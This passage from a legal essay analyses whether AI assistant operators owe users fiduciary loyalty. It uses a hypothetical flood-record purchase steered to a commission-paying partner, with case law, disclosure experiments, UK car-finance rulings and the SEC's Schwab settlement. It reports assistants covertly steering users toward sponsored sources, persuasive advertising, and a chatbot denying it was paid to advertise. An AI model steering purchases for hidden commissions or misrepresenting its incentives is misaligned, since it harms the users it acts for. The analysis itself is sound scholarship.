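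Lord Leggatt's reasoning is less favourable to users in Variant A. He would require proof that the fiduciary would not have made the profit without the breach, so the result depends on what the breach was. If the breach was the instruction to favour the partner, the operator would have earned the $1 anyway, because a careful assistant would have bought the same record. If the breach was accepting any secret commission, the operator would not have earned the $1 without it. Section 8.02 of the Restatement takes the second view, which seems better because the operator concealed a payment as well as an instruction.

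Not all courts outside England follow the English rule. In a 2020 case that Lord Briggs discusses, three brothers in Singapore managed a relative's estate and used its small shareholding to vote for their own reappointment as company directors. Their sisters claimed the directors' pay. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a breach must cause the profit, and it rejected the claim because the majority shareholders would have reappointed the brothers anyway. Lord Briggs disagreed with this reasoning but accepted the result because the estate's votes had played no significant part in the reappointment.

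### The user's sole interest or best interest

These decisions mostly fit a strict reading of loyalty, under which a fiduciary must act only in the principal's interest. Riedl and Desai describe agency this way. A looser reading allows the fiduciary to gain too, as long as she acts in the principal's best interest. Lange's position has elements of both. He says that loyalty does not stop a developer from running a profitable business or considering commercial factors, but also that a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds.

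The operator is in breach on both readings in the basic case, because the user paid $5 when something equally good was free. In Variant A, there is no breach on the looser reading, because the assistant bought the best record available and the operator's $1 was incidental. On the strict reading, the operator must give up the $1 even though the purchase was the right one, because it had its own reason to prefer the partner.

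The looser reading has some appeal, since requiring payment to a user who lost nothing gives that user a windfall. The strict reading might also lead cautious operators to avoid partner databases, leaving the next user with an incomplete record. But the strict reading restricts how operators earn money, and they could still buy from the partner if they declined the commission or passed the $1 on to the user.

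The looser reading is also hard to apply. Someone must decide whether the gaps in the public record mattered for this particular house, and the operator, which has the most information, also has $1 at stake. In Variant A, the operator served the user well only by luck, because it gave the assistant the same instruction as in the basic case, before anyone knew which sources would be complete. That instruction would have favoured the partner just as much if the public record had been perfect. The strict reading is therefore better for a hidden commission that depends on the assistant's choice. A flat subscription doesn't raise this problem, because the operator earns the same whichever database the assistant picks.

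Lange also argues that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest, if possible, before it causes trouble. Otherwise, the fiduciary must neutralise it, meaning prevent it from affecting decisions, and if that fails too, must stop the conflicted activity. He considers neutralising harder for AI than for financial advice, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company that trains an assistant to keep people engaged has built its own interest into the assistant's judgment.

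The flood-record conflict is simpler because the operator can remove it by ending the $1 payments. The operator could instead keep the payments, delete the instruction and hide the partner's identity from the assistant during the search. That might prevent steering, but the operator would still owe the $1 under the profit rule.

### When nobody intended the preference

In Variant D, where the preference came from training, the biased choice looks at first like a failure of care. Lange takes a similar view of satisfaction ratings, which developers use to improve assistants even though the ratings only roughly track what is good for users. He treats relying on them as initially a question of care. It can become a question of loyalty if the developer knows that this reliance serves users badly but leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. By the same reasoning, the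 operator would become disloyal once it knew about the preference for the partner and kept it for the commission.

But the operator could owe the $1 before anyone knew of the preference. Liability under the profit rule doesn't depend on fraud or bad faith, and the operator earned the money from a purchase it made for the user. It also had a conflict of interest from the time it signed the contract with the partner, whatever the assistant had learned. Variant D would raise purely a question of care only if the company had no tie to the partner, as with a separate developer that earned nothing from the sale.

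What the operator knows still matters for judging its later decisions. Suppose an engineer reports that the assistant often buys from the partner when the public record is just as good, and that retraining would take a month. The managers are acting loyally if they order the retraining and refund the commissions in the meantime, but not if they wait because the partner brings in $2 million.

Managers who delay retraining because it might damage the assistant's other abilities are harder to judge. The delay may be sensible, but neither the user nor a court could easily tell whether the commission had influenced it. The conflict rule exists partly so that principals do not have to rely on such judgments.

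If an AI assistant's preference for paid sources is disloyal only when the operator knows about it, the operator has a reason not to test for it. The duty of care reduces this incentive. On Lange's account, a fiduciary who could discover a problem but does not look breaches that duty, whatever an investigation would have found. An operator that avoided testing to protect its commission would arguably be disloyal too, because it would be staying ignorant for its own gain.

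### What the user could recover

The amount at stake depends on whether the court measures the user's loss or the operator's gain.

| Measure | One purchase | Two million purchases | Two million purchases in Variant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with the public record | $5 | $10 million | None |
| Loss compared with the independent database | $3 | $6 million | None |
| Operator's commission | $1 | $2 million | $2 million |

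Compensation aims to put users where they would have been without the breach. A loyal and careful agent would have used the free record, so $5 is the natural measure. The measure would be $3 if the agent had a good reason to pay the independent database, such as the public website being down that day.

English courts do consider what would have happened anyway when they compensate for a loss. In the earlier audit example, the tie could have caused anything from 17% to 83% of the partner's sales. Over two million purchases, that is a loss of about $1.7 million to $8.3 million. Users could argue that a loyal agent would have chosen the free record every time, which would make the loss the full $10 million. The court would have to decide whether to compare the operator with a loyal agent or with its own assistant without the tie.

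Disgorgement, which means giving up the gain, avoids this dispute because it requires no estimate of the users' losses. The operator would owe $1 per purchase, or $2 million in total. English law makes the principal choose between compensation and the profit. Users in the basic case would prefer the $5 in compensation if they could prove it, while users in Variant A could claim only the $1 profit. A court might let the operator keep something for its work. An allowance of 25%, as in *Rukhadze*, would reduce the $2 million to $1.5 million, but such allowances are discretionary, and an operator that hid its commission could not count on one.

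Because the court in *FHR* treated the secret commission as the principal's property, users would also be better protected if the operator went bankrupt. If ordinary creditors received ten cents for each dollar they were owed, a user with an ordinary claim to the $1 would get ten cents, but a user who owned the $1 could recover all of it if it could still be found. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *FHR*, a principal can also trace a commission into whatever the agent bought with it. So if the operator bought shares with the $2 million and they doubled in value, users could claim the shares. Tracing would be harder if the operator had mixed the commissions with its other income and spent them.

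A disloyal fiduciary may also lose its fees. In *Guinness PLC v. Ward* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company director who had put himself in a conflict of interest was not entitled to payment for his services. The operator of a free assistant has no fee from the user to lose. If the user paid $20 a month, losing one month's fee would cost the operator 20 times its commission on the flood record. A court might well reduce that amount, because the $20 also paid for tasks the assistant carried out loyally.

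The last remedy, rescission, cancels the purchase and returns each side to its earlier position. The user would seek it from the partner, which knew about the secret commission because it paid it. The user would get back $5, more than the operator's $1. But the user has read the flood record and can't return the knowledge. In the basic case, a court could reasonably treat the record as worth nothing to the user, since it was free elsewhere. In Variant A, the record may have been worth the full $5, which would leave little or nothing to refund.

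The partner might also owe the $1 commission itself if it had promised the money but not yet paid it. In an 1879 case described in *FHR*, a director negotiated his company's purchase of a property for £20,000 after the seller had secretly promised him £3,000 of the price. The seller never paid him, and the court ordered the seller to pay the £3,000 to the company instead.

Few users would sue over $5, so suppose that claims succeed for only 10% of the two million purchases. If each successful user recovers the $1 commission (disgorgement), the operator pays $200,000 and keeps $1.8 million. If each recovers $5 (compensation), the operator pays $1 million and keeps $1 million. Ignoring legal costs and lost fees, compensation would cancel the operator's gain only if users recovered it on at least 20% of purchases, and disgorgement only if they recovered it on every purchase. Without group claims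 or public enforcement, an operator could break its duty, pay every user who sued and still make a profit.

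## Whether disclosure or consent cures the conflict

The operator would owe none of these remedies if the user had validly consented to the conflict. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement sets four requirements for an agent seeking consent:

1. The agent acts in good faith when asking for it.
2. The agent discloses every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It may leave out facts that the principal has shown they already know or do not want to know.
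3. The agent deals fairly with the principal in other respects.
4. The consent covers a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

Variants B and C of the flood-record case come out very differently.

| Requirement | Variant B: the terms of service mention the tie | Variant C: the user sees three priced sources and the $1 |
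|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Doubtful if the operator expected few people to read the terms | Met if the operator designed the screen to inform |
| Material facts | Not met, since the terms leave out the instruction and the free record | Met if the user also learns that the three records are equally good |
| Fair dealing | Doubtful, because the assistant buys without showing alternatives | Met if the assistant describes the sources neutrally |
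| Specific act or type | Met only if the terms describe this kind of purchase | Met, since the user picks one record |

Variant C would fail if the screen showed only prices, because a user might reasonably assume that a $5 record is better than a free one. The operator should tell the user what it knows about how the records compare, even if it doesn't know exactly.

### Consent given in advance

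The fourth requirement lets a user consent in advance, so terms of service are not automatically useless. Suppose they included the sentence, "When we buy property data for you, we choose our partner, which charges $5 and pays us $1, even if the same record is free elsewhere." This describes a type of transaction and gives the facts that matter. Few operators would want users to notice it, but it might secure valid consent if the operator made sure they did.

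A vaguer sentence, such as "we may earn commissions from some partners", would probably fail. DeMott describes a comparable 2012 Delaware case in which shareholders had approved a plan that let directors award themselves shares without any meaningful limit. The court held that this approval did not shield the awards, and the directors had to prove that the amounts were fair. DeMott also notes that consent to one breach does not extend to a different one, just as someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off.

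The operator also could not argue that the user would have agreed if asked. DeMott explains that consent depends on what actually happened. The user in Variant A would very likely have agreed to buy the only complete record, but the operator never asked. In Variant D, the operator can disclose the $1 but not a learned preference it doesn't know about. Section 8.06 also covers facts an agent should know, so the user's consent could still be defective if ordinary testing would have revealed the preference.

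Courts sometimes infer consent from a well-known business practice. A photographer who specialised in babies sued her picture agency for accepting other people's baby photographs, and the court ruled against her because she knew such agencies offer clients a range of pictures. An operator might argue that everybody knows free assistants earn commissions. But in the cases DeMott discusses, the practices were familiar and served most clients' interests. Buying a $5 record when an equally good one is free does not serve users' interests, and they have no obvious way to find out that it happens.

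### Why the same terms may do more under contract law

Terms that narrow an agent's job, like the auction contract in *Kohler*, can bind the principal even if the agent withheld material facts. In *Reale v. Sotheby's* (2000), another of DeMott's cases, a coin collector said he had told the auction house not to involve an expert he intensely disliked. The house consulted the expert anyway. Its contract gave it "complete discretion" over consulting experts, and a New York court held that it had no duty to obey the collector's wish or to tell him.

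A sentence in the terms of service could therefore fail as consent to a commission but still limit what the operator has agreed to do for the user. That limit would fail if a court decided that the operator's job was to choose the source.

If the operator is not a fiduciary, the user's position is even weaker. A contract generally lets each side pursue its own interests within the agreed terms, and a user can be bound by terms they never read. The commission clause in Variant B would therefore leave the user few grounds for complaint under contract law, though consumer-protection law might still apply. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill in the US Senate, includes a ban on waivers.

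### What disclosure offers, and what it costs

Disclosure leaves the decision with the user, who may have good reasons to choose the partner, such as recognising its name, wanting its customer support, or being happy to help fund a free assistant. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) similarly concludes from a survey of 48 people that users will tolerate advertisements in answers only if they are clearly disclosed, responsible and relevant. The sample is too small to estimate how many people hold that view.

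Seller funding can also make an assistant cheaper. In Variant A, the partner's $1 helps pay for the service and costs the user nothing extra, unless the partner has raised its price to cover it. But in the basic case, the user spends $5 so that the operator can earn $1. The user would be better off paying the operator $1 directly and using the free record.

A disclosure rule is also fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether the operator discloses a commission on screen, whereas testing whether the assistant steers users towards paid sources can take thousands of trials and the operator's cooperation.

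Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. Disclosure is also less useful when an assistant acts for its user, because the user may never see the options it rejected. The user in the flood-record example would learn about the conflict from a message reading "we earned $1 on this purchase", but would not learn that a free record existed.

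Asking for approval each time would solve that problem but remove the convenience that led the user to delegate. If reading a prompt takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, each approval costs about 17 cents. That may be reasonable for a $5 record but makes no sense for a one-cent weather report. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore require consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance, but not before every step.

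### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005; details in Cain's doctoral dissertation). Each of the 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either an adviser or an estimator for six rounds. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned up to $5 for accuracy.

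The researchers varied how they paid the advisers. In one group, advisers, like estimators, earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of those two groups could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
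|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion above adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. Estimators distrusted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

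Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict. Advisers may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing, or they may have inflated their figures because they expected estimators to discount them.

The evidence is firmer for advisers than for estimators. The increase in advisers' exaggeration was statistically significant, but the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). The results are also harder to interpret because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. In the disclosed group, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off than in the other groups.

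A follow-up with 261 participants used house prices, which they could judge better. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published this work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). When Sah repeated the main study in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates, but when she combined her data with the original, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

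Other experiments have found that disclosure can help. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, reports that it reduced bias where advisers saw the norm as putting clients first, and increased bias where the norm was self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such results carry over to real life. They argue that the favourable experiments made advisers' lies unrealistically obvious, for example by giving advisers a narrow range for the true value and later revealing it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the criticism fits the flood-record case well, because a correct record gives the user no feedback about the choice of source.

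It is less clear whether the coin-jar result applies to software. An assistant has no conscience to ease, so any moral licensing would have to occur among the operator's staff, who might write a stronger sales instruction once a lawyer had approved the notice. They might also do so if labels reduced sales.

In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to help the adviser. This pressure may be weaker with an AI assistant, since refusing a chatbot's suggestion is probably less awkward than refusing a doctor's, but the experiments did not test that.

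### Labels in chatbot answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers for *GenAI Advertising* (2024). Their 179 participants used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a "Sponsored" link that opened an explanation. About half of the last group did not notice the link, and no more than four people clicked it. Around 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

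With the stronger of the two models, people rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings, which gives an operator a commercial reason not to label them.

People can notice an advertisement and still be swayed by it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

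| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

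Warnings and labels roughly doubled participants' detection score. This score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. Even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half the participants choosing a sponsored book.

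The chatbot's wording mattered far more than the label. People chose sponsored books 34 points less often when the chatbot still listed the same kind of books first but described them neutrally. An operator that wants Variant C to give users a real choice should therefore pay more attention to what the assistant writes beside the word "Sponsored" than to the word's size.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 in place of their book, and repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that some of them had not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels. The experiment did not measure financial harm, because the books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse on average.

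An operator that places advertisements where users prefer them may put its disclosures where fewer people see them. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments of answers that were identical except for where the advertisement appeared. People tended to prefer less visible placements, and they preferred the advertisement closer to the end of the answer when it was labelled.

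Better notices may not be enough in medicine either. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) found that letters about doctors' ties to industry informed patients effectively, but concluded that disclosure was no panacea if patients were supposed to allow for possible bias when making decisions.

### Designs between silence and constant prompts

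A user could set standing preferences once, such as "use a free source if it is equally good" or "never buy from a company that pays you". This avoids repeated prompts and replaces a general clause in the terms with choices the user has made. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* also proposes tying an assistant's actions to explicit consumer preferences. Maier and colleagues' tests of added requests give the approach some support, although each request applied to a single message and was not a stored setting.

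A preference also helps legally. If the assistant ignored the first rule and bought the $5 record, the operator would have both disobeyed an instruction and earned a hidden commission. A user could instead permit partner purchases that cost up to $1 more than the best alternative, which might count as consent to a specified type of transaction. A box the operator had ticked in advance would be much weaker evidence of consent.

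Spending thresholds limit how often an assistant asks for approval, but a threshold based on price alone is easy to avoid. If the assistant had to ask before spending more than $4, a seller that pays the operator could charge $3.99. It would be better for the assistant to ask whenever the operator has a financial tie to the seller and the purchase exceeds some small amount. Suppose an assistant makes 200 purchases a month and the operator has a tie to the seller in ten of them. At 30 seconds each, approving every purchase would take the user 100 minutes, while approving only those ten would take five.

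The assistant could keep a log of rejected options, listing each source it considered, the price, any tie to the operator and the reason for rejecting it. The log would show users the alternatives they otherwise never see, and give them the feedback that Cain and Banker think real advice usually lacks. The user who bought the flood record could later discover the free one and ask for a refund. Few people would read a log over a $5 purchase, but a consumer group with permission from thousands of users could look for patterns in their logs.

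An assistant that went straight to the partner would have no rejected options to record, so the log should also show where it searched. The operator would normally keep the log. The prices and sources recorded in it would be better evidence than the model's stated reasons.

When a tool returns a paid item, the user sees the sponsorship label only if the model includes it in its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues, whose census found that few such advertisements carry an explicit label, propose attaching separate data to each paid item. These data would identify the advertiser, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software would display them beside the item, whatever the model wrote.

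The proposal depends on tool owners declaring their advertisements honestly, though software could check some declarations against the commission codes in links. The proposal would also need an addition to cover the flood-record case, where the $1 comes from a private contract and the operator may control the display. A wallet from an independent company could check each payment against a list of the operator's declared partners.

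Because a label does little to counter persuasive wording, the wallet should also generate the descriptions of sources from fixed fields. Before paying, the user looking for flood records would see "Public record, free", "Independent database, $2" and "Partner database, $5, pays your assistant's operator $1", with no added text from the model.

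## How the law treats human advisers and brokers paid by sellers

Sellers were paying people who chose goods for others long before software made such choices. *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (Reed, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case from around 1900. An English firm sued a supplier that had sold it £28,000 of cigars and cigarettes over many years and had secretly paid the firm's buyers 2.5% of the sales, £700 in all. A jury found that the prices were fair, but the court still let the firm recover the £700 from the supplier. The flood-record user in Variant A is in a similar position, having paid a fair price to a seller that secretly rewarded whoever chose it.

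Those buyers worked for the firm, so they were clearly supposed to act in its interest. Car dealers, stockbrokers and estate agents are harder to classify. Four facts help to compare them with an assistant's operator: who agreed to act for whom, who paid, what the customer could see, and whether any duty came from a court or a statute.

### Car dealers who arrange loans

Most car buyers in Britain use credit, and the dealer often arranges it. The dealer picks an offer from a panel of lenders, gives the customer the lender's paperwork and receives a commission from the lender. Three customers sued their lenders over these commissions, and the courts heard their claims together in *Hopcraft*. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the dealers were the customers' fiduciaries. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on August 1, 2025.

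One of the three, a postman named Wrench, bought two cars. He testified that each dealership had promised to get him the best rate or terms, and the lender's lawyers did not directly challenge this. For the second car, a BMW, the dealer could set his interest rate from 3.25% to 8.25%, and a higher rate earned it a larger commission. The dealer chose 4.32% and received a commission of £408.98. The only notice Wrench got was a sentence in the lender's terms saying "A commission may be payable by us to the broker".

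In its summary of the ruling, the UK Supreme Court said the dealers owed no loyalty, partly because they were selling cars throughout and any reasonable onlooker would have expected them to look after their own interests. They also did not offer to find loans as a separate service, never said they would put their interests aside, and had no power to commit a customer to a loan. The court added that a promise to find the best deal is "not the same as an offer to act ...".

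That last point weakens any argument that relies on an operator's advertising. An English court might not treat even "we compare every source and choose the best value for you" as an undertaking of loyalty. The other reasons apply less well to the flood-record operator, because it had no product of its own to sell, finding the record was the whole service, and its assistant could spend the user's money.

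The dealers' commissions were hidden too, but customers could at least see that the dealer wanted to sell them a car, which put them on guard. A shop's own AI assistant is closer to the dealer's position, since it is obvious to anyone using Walmart's assistant, Sparky, that Walmart is the seller. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not, though the figure may partly reflect which shoppers choose to use it.

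The court left open a different answer for brokers who only arrange loans. Reed and colleagues explain that these brokers don't automatically owe loyalty, but the facts of a particular case may create the duty. Where the duty exists, a warning that the broker "may" receive commission is not enough. The court overruled a 2007 decision that had treated partial disclosure as a defence to a bribery claim, and it held that whoever pays a fiduciary a secret commission owes the customer that amount. On this reasoning, if the flood-record operator were a fiduciary, the user could also claim the $1 from the partner.

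### How one borrower won without a duty of loyalty

Johnson, a factory supervisor, bought his first car in 2017, a used Suzuki Swift priced at £6,499. FirstRand lent him £6,399 and paid the dealer £1,650.95. The dealer had contracted to give FirstRand first refusal on all its customers. But it handed Johnson a document that listed 22 potential lenders and promised to show him the product that "best meets your individual requirements". He signed it without reading it.

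Johnson won under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. According to the UK Supreme Court, a hidden commission does not always make a relationship unfair. In this case, the commission equalled 25% of the loan and 55% of everything Johnson paid for credit, and the document gave a false picture of how the dealer chose lenders. His failure to read it counted only slightly against him, because he had no commercial experience and the relevant statements were not prominent. The court ordered FirstRand to pay him the commission with interest.

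Johnson recovered the money without showing that the commission had raised the price of his car or that the dealer owed him loyalty. The profit rule would have led to much the same payment. But that rule applies however small the profit is, whereas section 140A requires a judgment about fairness that depends heavily on the size of the commission.

The statute covers only credit, so the flood-record user could not rely on it. Its reasoning gives a mixed result when applied by analogy. The partner's $1 is 20% of the price, well below the 55% in Johnson. But the instruction to favour the partner resembles FirstRand's right of first refusal, and it would look even worse if the operator had told users that the assistant compared sources for them.

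### The British compensation scheme

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, set up a scheme in March 2026 to compensate other borrowers. The scheme covers 12.1 million agreements made between 2007 and 2024, according to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). The average payment would be about £830. If 75% of eligible borrowers claimed, lenders would pay £7.5 billion.

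A borrower qualifies if nobody clearly disclosed one of three arrangements:

- The dealer could raise the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the cost of credit and 10% of the loan.
- The dealer used only one lender or gave one lender first refusal.

Most borrowers would receive the average of the commission and their estimated loss. Under the same formula, a flood-record user in the basic case would receive $3, the average of the operator's $1 commission and the user's $5 loss. If users claimed on 75% of two million purchases, compensation would total $4.5 million, compared with $2 million in commissions. A scheme run by a regulator could therefore remove the profit that an operator might keep if it had to pay only the few users who sued. In Britain, however, the lenders who paid the commissions must fund the compensation, so under an equivalent scheme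 the partner would pay.

Two exceptions in the scheme would matter for assistants. The first treats commissions of £150 or less as fair, or £120 for older loans, because the FCA thinks such sums are unlikely to have influenced the broker. A similar exception for assistants would cover every flood record sold. The FCA's reasoning may not apply to software, because the size of the commission made little difference to the model that Maier and colleagues tested.

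The second exception covers a dealer tied to one lender when customers could see the link, for instance because the carmaker, dealer and lender shared a name. By that reasoning, an Amazon assistant that recommends Amazon's own goods would be easier to defend than the flood-record operator, whose partner has a different name.

Borrowers may wait a long time for the money because three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged the scheme. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that some critics say the scheme favours consumers too much, while others say it favours lenders too much. Norman (2026), in *Motor finance legal battle set for February 2027*, reports that lenders owned by carmakers object to a blanket assumption that most customers lost money. An AI assistant's operator could raise the same objection if a regulator used an audit of the assistant to award compensation to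 every user.

In July 2026 the tribunal hearing the case suspended the parts of the scheme that require lenders to calculate and pay compensation. The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027. On November 26 the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when estimating losses, and it asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) puts the average effect at under £10 per agreement. If the scheme survives without an appeal, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If it falls, a revised scheme could delay payments until 2028 or later, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*.

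### Investment advisers and stockbrokers

American investment advisers face stricter rules than British car dealers. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment markets regulator, sued a firm that sold a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. Six times in 1960, without telling its subscribers, the firm traded a company's shares shortly before publishing advice about them, then profited when the price moved.

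Lower courts refused to order the firm to disclose such trades, because the SEC had not proved that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC. It read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as an attempt to eliminate, or at least expose, conflicts that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that was not disinterested.

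The word "unconsciously" helps the user in Variant D, where nobody intended the assistant to favour the partner. The $1 did not create that preference, but it could incline the operator's managers to leave it uncorrected. Under the court's reasoning, they should at least disclose the payment, even if they sincerely believe it does not affect them.

The duty in *Capital Gains* came from both Congress and the courts. The section of the Act at issue bans fraud and does not mention loyalty, but the justices read it in light of the trust that clients place in advisers. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act lets clients cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not sue for damages.

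In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court narrowed who counts as an adviser, holding that the Investment Advisers Act does not cover genuine publications that offer the same impersonal advice to every reader. An AI assistant that answers one person's question about a house's flood record resembles an adviser more than a newsletter, but the Act would not apply because a flood record is not an investment.

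Stockbrokers also recommend investments, but they typically earn a commission on each trade. The Act excludes a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to that business and who takes no special payment for the advice. Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors. When recommending an investment, a broker must act in the customer's best interest, not put its own interest first, and disclose the important facts about its conflicts. Firms must also end sales contests and quotas tied to selling particular investments within a limited period.

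The rule still lets brokers earn commissions, and they don't need the customer's informed consent to each conflict. A broker's duty generally ends with the recommendation, while an adviser's lasts as long as the relationship. In the basic case, a flood-record operator under a similar rule would break it by choosing a $5 record over an equally good free one. In Variant A, it could buy from the partner and keep the $1 if it disclosed the payment.

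The operator earns money like a broker, because the seller pays it for each sale, but its control over the purchase makes it look more like an adviser. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's investments has gone beyond advice incidental to brokerage, although temporary or limited discretion may be acceptable. An assistant with $10 to spend on one record has limited discretion, but one that manages a household's shopping all year has a great deal.

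### Schwab's automated adviser

The SEC has applied the adviser's duty to software. In June 2022 it settled with three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated service that invested clients' savings without charging an advisory fee. The service kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its affiliated bank. The bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

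From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method to decide how much cash they held, and that the service sought optimal returns. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab also advertised that the service had no hidden fees.

The SEC charged the subsidiaries with violating the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions by making misleading statements and failing to disclose these facts. It did not allege that holding cash or profiting from it was unlawful in itself. The subsidiaries agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, $187 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

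Schwab's service works most like the flood-record assistant of all the human and automated intermediaries discussed here. In both cases, a company decided in advance what its software would favour, the software applied that decision to each client, and an affiliate profited. Neither service charged clients directly for the advice. Schwab's clients could see the cash on their statements, though not what it was likely to cost them, whereas the flood-record user never saw the free record.

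The Schwab subsidiaries already owed clients loyalty as registered investment advisers, so the SEC did not have to ask whether a user's trust in software could create the duty. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also places the duty on the company that deploys the software. It warns that one human adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 automated accounts with no real chance to exercise judgment on any of them. The Schwab case suggests that a claim could still succeed in that situation, because the SEC pursued the company over what it had designed and what it had told clients, and did not have to find an adviser who had made a bad decision about a particular account.

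The settlement also leaves open whether frank disclosure would have been enough. If Schwab had written, "We hold more cash than is usually good for you, because our bank profits from it," it would have been hard to accuse the firm of misleading clients. But an adviser must also give advice in the client's best interest, and warning a client about bad advice does not satisfy that duty.

### The rule the SEC withdrew

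In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule under which disclosing some conflicts of interest would not have been enough. Brokers and advisers that used predictive software with investors would have had to check whether the software took the firm's interests into account. If the software put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

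Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. Critics objected that its definition of the technology covered even ordinary spreadsheets, and that existing duties already addressed the problem. They were right about the breadth, since a firm would have had to examine much harmless software to find the few programs that steered anyone. Schwab's settlement gives some support to their second objection, though the SEC brought that case only after clients had held the cash for years.

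The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The withdrawal did not change advisers' and brokers' existing duties, so a firm still cannot escape them by using software.

If the proposal had covered purchases of flood records, the operator would have had to delete the instruction to favour its partner. It is less certain how the proposal would have applied to Variant D, because the model had no information about the $1 and so did not take the operator's interest into account, even though its choices served that interest.

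### Estate agents and payments for referrals

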